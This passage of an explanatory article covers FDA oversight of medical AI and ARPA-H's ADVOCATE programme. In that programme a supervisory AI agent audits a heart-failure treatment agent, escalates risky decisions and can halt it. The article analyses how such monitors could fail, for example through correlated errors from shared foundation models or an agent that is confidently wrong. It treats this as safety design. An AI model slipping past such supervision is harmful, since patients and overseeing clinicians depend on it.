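The paper's strongest claim is that repeatedly evaluating AI models "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme". A rough calculation shows why three FDA officials might think so. Testing 1,000 devices four times a year, in only 50 hospitals each, would take 200,000 evaluations a year. By comparison, the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through its most common route.

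But the number of sites is not a decisive obstacle, because regulators rarely do this kind of testing themselves. They set a standard, make others do the tests and inspect the results. The FDA already oversees repeated local checks of mammography at more than 8,000 clinics, which must be accredited and pass regular inspections under a 1992 law.

The better argument for the claim is that each AI model is hard to test. Mammography machines all do much the same job, and inspectors can check them with a standard plastic block. To find out whether an AI model is still right, someone has to compare its answers with what was actually wrong with the patients, which may only become clear from a biopsy months later. They have to do this separately for each model. No current scheme does that on a large scale, and a bigger FDA budget alone would not make the diagnoses arrive sooner.

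The authors expected industry to do much of the work. They wrote that regulation "begins with responsible conduct and quality management by sponsors" (the companies that submit products) and that industry and others outside the FDA needed to do more to assess AI. They wanted companies, universities and the agency to develop the monitoring tools together.

They also thought the FDA might need new powers from Congress. They gave the example of a pilot programme for precertifying software, in which the agency tried assessing the software's maker as well as each product. Califf similarly told Investment Reports that the FDA could review AI devices better if it had more flexibility to tailor its requirements to them.

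Relying on companies has a weakness, because a company that monitors its own product well may have to report that it is failing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in 2026 that vendors should make sure their products keep working well but that "that's not always happening". She said academic medical centres such as hers examine AI tools closely themselves. Small rural hospitals are unlikely to have the staff for that, though they often have the fewest specialists and the most to gain from medical AI. The authors recognised a similar problem for small developers but did not say who would pay for the monitoring.

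Many of the published responses came from firms that advise the industry, and these firms read the paper mainly as a guide to future policy. Sedgwick noted that the paper had no legal or regulatory force but told companies to study it anyway. Axendia, a consultancy, advised them to consider the FDA's approach from the start of product design. In February 2025 the authors published another piece in JAMA, on patients' perspectives. A year earlier, Warraich, Marston and Califf had called patients' input critical in their article on chronic disease.

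### How FDA policy has changed since

In January 2025, in the last weeks of Califf's term, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle, much as the JAMA paper had recommended. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

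Meanwhile, the agency relaxed its oversight of some simpler software. On January 6, 2026, Marty Makary, then commissioner, announced revised guidance on wearables and clinical decision support software, which gives doctors recommendations about a patient's care. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that he also promised a "new regulatory framework for AI".

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe an example from cardiology in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the company still needs the agency's permission to sell it. The guidance does not make clear how soon the predicted event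 must be for the company to need permission.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Many of the old policies do remain, as Covington says, but some heart-risk software can now reach doctors without FDA review, and any monitoring of it is up to the company and the hospital.

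The agency has been more cautious about generative AI, which includes large language models. By September 2026 it had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI. It has allowed some generative AI devices into a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

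On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency would rank their risk by how serious the consequences of a mistake would be and how much the software does on its own. The least autonomous software only gives information, and the most autonomous acts without a clinician's supervision. The FDA is also considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard examinations followed by checks on real or simulated patients.

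Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also asks whether AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, need additional oversight. The firm warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments and plans to draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027.

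Much of this follows the 2024 paper, including the emphasis on monitoring and on new tests for language models. The FDA is now also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether new powers are needed. Accepting more uncertainty could bring useful products to patients sooner, but it depends on the kind of monitoring that Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf said neither developers nor clinicians were ready to do.

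## What is he trying to build at ARPA-H?

Warraich is trying to build an AI agent that treats people with heart failure between clinic visits, and a separate agent that checks its decisions. He had the idea in August 2024 while advising Califf, according to Forbes' *Why The Federal Government Wants Agentic AI To Treat Heart Failure* (2026). He told the magazine that the FDA had the authority to regulate such a product, "but for something like this you need to fund new science."

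He moved to ARPA-H that December. The FDA reviews the products companies submit, whereas an ARPA-H programme manager picks a problem, funds teams to work on it and drops teams that fall behind. Warraich therefore has far more influence over a product than he had as an FDA adviser, though the FDA still decides whether anyone may sell it.

### From the call for proposals to the awards

ARPA-H asked for proposals on January 13, 2026, and had nearly 300 first-stage submissions by the end of March. Staff used language models to help summarise them but left the decisions to human experts, according to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews*. The agency planned to choose teams by June but announced them on September 9. It has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million programme.

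ARPA-H describes the six teams as follows, with details of Atman's system from Hodson:

| Part | Team | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent | Atman Health | A language model talks to patients; a separate engine with more than 9,000 written criteria makes the clinical decisions |
| Clinical agent | Tempus AI | Extends the company's existing patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring and closer analysis when a patient's health changes |
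| Clinical agent | UpDoc | A language model handles conversation; rules built by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | Filters out unusual cases, screens them against rules, then uses an auditing agent for deeper checks |
| Trials | Duke University | Tests the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, with the American Heart Association |
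| Trials | Kaiser Permanente | Tests them across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

UpDoc (2026) announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA had joined the initiative.

Some of the winning designs are more cautious than the call for proposals. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) described agents that would use the reasoning of large language models to adjust treatment. Atman does not use its language model for clinical decisions. Its chief executive, Rahul Patel, argues that a language model cannot be allowed to act alone on reasoning nobody can examine. Written rules can be examined, and they give the same answer every time. But they cover only the situations their writers thought of, and many people with heart failure are old and have several other diseases.

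ARPA-H estimates that success would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone, or about $3,600 for each of the 7.7 million Americans with the condition. Saving that much would require a very large fall in hospital admissions, so the estimate is better read as a hope than a forecast.

### What the two agents would do

A patient's own doctor would prescribe the clinical agent, much like a drug. It would read the patient's records, collect data from wearable monitors, answer questions and arrange appointments. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich said it should handle what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as working out whether someone is in heart failure or increasing the dose of a medicine. ARPA-H wants it to make some prescription changes without waiting for a doctor.

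The supervisory agent would review the patient's messages and the clinical agent's output as they come in. It would estimate how urgent the case is, how likely the answer is to be wrong, and how much harm could follow from acting or from doing nothing. It could then let the action proceed, send it to a clinician, or stop the clinical agent and put it into safe mode. ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to work for any disease, so that hospitals could later use it to monitor other companies' agents. Warraich is trying to supply the monitoring that he and his coauthors called for in JAMA.

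An invented case shows how the two might work together. A 74-year-old woman with heart failure tells the clinical agent that her ankles are swollen and she has gained two kilograms in three days, which suggests fluid is building up. The agent asks whether she is short of breath, and she says no. If she had said yes, it would have called the care team at once. It checks her blood pressure and her last blood test, finds nothing alarming, and proposes raising the dose of her diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, and repeating the blood test in a week.

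The supervisory agent then audits the proposal and finds that the last blood test is seven weeks old, and that another doctor has since prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which can cause fluid retention and strain the kidneys. It holds the dose change and alerts a clinician, who stops the painkiller and orders a new test. Developers could use that correction to improve both agents. If the test had been recent and the patient had not been prescribed the painkiller, the higher dose might have gone ahead without human approval.

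### Why the supervisor is harder to build

Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisory agent was the harder part. Developers can check a heart failure agent against detailed treatment guidelines. The supervisory agent has to detect mistakes that other developers' software makes about any disease, and ARPA-H wants it to respond in under a second.

After two years, ARPA-H wants the clinical agent to make serious errors less than 3% of the time and the supervisor to judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If the agent made a serious error in 3% of its decisions and the supervisor missed 5% of those errors, about one decision in 670 would be an undetected serious error. At that rate, if the agent made one decision a month for every American with heart failure, there would be almost 140,000 undetected serious errors a year.

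The figure doesn't justify giving up, because doctors make serious errors too, and a patient left for years on too low a dose also comes to harm. But it is based on the optimistic assumption that the two agents fail independently. ARPA-H requires the agents to be developed and trained separately for this reason, but it also ruled out building new foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath such systems. Both agents will be built on existing ones, and if those were trained on much the same text, a case that causes the clinical agent to make an error may cause the supervising agent to make one too.

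The programme also has three teams working on the clinical agent but only one, Stanford's, working on the supervisor. If Stanford's design falls short, ARPA-H has no other to turn to. Stanford's independence from UpDoc may also be in question, because *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes UpDoc as a startup based at Stanford Medicine. This is not evidence that the UpDoc and Stanford teams share code or staff, but it makes the outside evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, more important.

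### The timetable and the trials

The call for proposals set out 39 months of work, which ARPA-H's September announcement rounds up to four years. Counting from that announcement, the main dates are roughly these:

| When | What should happen |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | First prototypes ready for early testing |
| June 2027 | Outside evaluation with simulated patients begins |
| September 2027 | ARPA-H may drop weaker teams |
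| June 2028 | Second evaluation begins, comparing the agents with cardiologists |
| September 2028 | Deadline for submission to the FDA; second selection |
| To December 2029 | Randomized studies against usual care |

The teams building clinical agents must submit to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, but the large randomized studies start only after that, so the agency's first evidence will come mostly from simulations, comparisons with cardiologists and small studies. Atman, for example, plans a study at one medical centre in "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations but does not act on them. The FDA could ask for more evidence or wait for results from the randomized studies. If it does neither, it would rely heavily on monitoring after release, which Warraich considers the harder part of the programme.

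Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years, about a quarter of the budget. Its randomized trial will enrol about 2,500 patients, half of whom will get care supported by the agent. That should be enough patients to show whether more of them reach the right doses, but probably too few to show whether fewer die. If about 125 people (10%) in the usual-care group died within a year and 100 died in the other group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Duke's sites will add patients. Manesh Patel, the project's technical lead, says in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof."

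Kaiser also describes a less independent agent than the one Warraich wants. It will help patients and their physicians make treatment decisions, and the researchers promise "appropriate cardiologist oversight" when they bring it into clinics. A good result would show that doctors who use the agent give better care, but it would provide much less evidence about an agent that changes doses on its own.

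### Why he chose heart failure and the FDA

Warraich dislikes the term "AI doctor", and he chose one disease mainly for a legal reason. He told Fierce Healthcare that the FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor but can authorize "a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure." With a stated intended use, the agency knows which patients to study and which results count.

He also wanted a case in which mistakes matter. Companies can argue that much low-risk health software does not need FDA oversight, but they could not argue this about software that changes patients' heart drugs, so the agency will have to decide what evidence it needs. Warraich says he makes neither regulatory policy nor payment models, but that he can use new technology as a "forcing function". He expects a finished product to make the FDA settle questions it could otherwise leave open.

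The FDA is a willing partner. The law allows ARPA-H to reimburse it for work that speeds up health technology, and Rick Abramson, who now runs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, publicly praised the programme in September. Close contact with the FDA should keep the teams from collecting the wrong data. It also means the FDA is helping to shape a product it must later judge, although it advises ordinary applicants too.

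His legal argument gets weaker as the agent does more. ARPA-H's plan covers high blood pressure, high cholesterol and irregular heartbeat as well as heart failure, and includes diagnosis and diet. In slides he presented for the US health department in June, Warraich outlined an agent for chronic disease in general, with functions from administration to high-risk tasks (collected in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI*, 2026). Such a product would be much closer to the AI doctor that he says the FDA cannot authorize.

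The same slides show that the programme follows closely from his own research. Three of the five figures he used to argue that heart care needs to change, including the share of counties without a cardiologist, come from papers he helped write. The figures may still be right, but someone independent should check them before they guide policy.

In *Building Trust in the Next Generation of Healthcare AI*, a July 2026 episode of The Big Unlock podcast, he argued that medicine must develop and evaluate AI at the same time. He thinks lasting trust will depend on clinical evidence, familiar regulatory routes and real-time monitoring. He also called AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, one of the next frontiers.

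### Doctors' concerns about oversight

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts that AI could help physicians reach more patients. But he told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety", because mistakes in diagnosis or treatment can kill. The American Heart Association supports the programme but stresses that it does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists.

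ARPA-H responds that the agent extends the clinical team. A clinician prescribes it, it has to call for help when needed, and the health systems in the trials must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. This only partly addresses Whyte's concern, because ARPA-H also says its overarching goal for the supervisory agent is to remove the need for clinicians to approve each output, and the health systems will largely decide which decisions are routine and which are high-risk.

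There is a good reason to want the agent to change doses without a cardiologist's approval. If a cardiologist has to approve every change, the number of patients the agent can help still depends on the number of cardiologists. Whyte's organisation represents doctors, who have a professional interest in keeping that role, but the worry about safety doesn't depend on that interest. The trials could address it by comparing dose changes that clinicians approved with those made without approval.

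### Is medicine ready for autonomous agents?

Two days after the call for proposals, University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) named ARPA-H's programme as one reason to expect more autonomous tools, and said medicine was unprepared for them. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, they describe an AI agent working more or less alone while a human monitors it and takes over difficult cases. They compare that human to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. The arrangement works only if the AI can identify the cases it can't handle, and they say AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

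The supervisory agent responds directly to this problem, since a separate system can call a clinician even when the clinical agent is confidently wrong. But the supervisor faces the same problem, because it must detect its own uncertainty. ARPA-H will at least test this, and wants the supervisor to assess uncertainty correctly more than 95% of the time.

Goodman and Morgan also worry about the hand-off to clinicians, who may miss something important if they get too little information or too much. ARPA-H has set a quality target for the summaries sent to clinicians, but a good summary is not much use to a clinician who has forty others to read. The people running the trials will need to count how many alerts staff receive and how many they act on.

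The two researchers also want independent scientists to have access to companies' data. Warraich hopes the supervisor will be open source, which would partly meet that request by letting outsiders inspect it. But he expects the clinical agents to be proprietary, and open code for the supervisor would not by itself give outsiders the patient data needed to test those agents.

### The case for licensing AI like a doctor

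Some health policy researchers think device regulation is the wrong way to oversee clinical AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern write in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that the FDA has applied device regulation mostly to narrow, well-defined tasks, while language models already support diagnosis and treatment. They and Ateev Mehrotra propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurses.

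Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how it would work in a rural clinic. An AI system would first have to match or beat the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat patients under supervision, as a resident does, and finally receive a licence for certain tasks, renewable every year or two. Congress would create a new federal office to run the scheme.

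Warraich does not appear to have replied to this proposal directly, but his preference for familiar regulatory routes suggests how he might. The FDA can regulate a heart failure agent under existing law, whereas a licensing office would need an act of Congress. ADVOCATE also includes much of what supporters of licensing want, including comparison with human specialists, a supervised start and continuous checks.

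For an agent that only manages heart failure, his route looks better, because it is available now and tests whether patients stay out of hospital, which exam scores predict poorly. Licensing makes more sense for a general agent. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and depression would be badly served by three separately authorized agents that each adjust one set of drugs, and no single intended use describes that patient's care well.

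### Comparable products, and news since the awards

The closest product the FDA is known to have authorized comes from one of the selected teams. The agency cleared UpDoc's diabetes software as a drug dose calculator on December 23, 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Patients talk to the software about their insulin, and it adjusts the dose under a plan set by their clinician. *The Weekly Inference*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

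UpDoc calls this the first FDA-cleared software with a language model that talks to patients. That seems to conflict with the FDA's count of no authorized devices using generative AI, unless the agency excludes products in which the model only handles the conversation. Either way, the clearance helps Warraich's case because it shows that such a product can be cleared for a narrow intended use. But insulin dosing under a doctor's plan is a much smaller task than managing four classes of heart drug.

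Utah has bypassed the FDA. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the state began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's oversight. Renewing a prescription is easier than deciding to change the dose. But if other states follow, companies may see less reason to spend years on the FDA route that Warraich is trying to open.

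There has been little public news of the programme since September. UpDoc planned a talk on its approach for October 23, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Agentic AI in Cardiovascular Care Delivery* (2026). On December 3, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page still named Warraich as programme manager. ARPA-H normally appoints managers for renewable three-year terms, so if his is not renewed he would leave in December 2027, about nine months before the teams must submit to the FDA.
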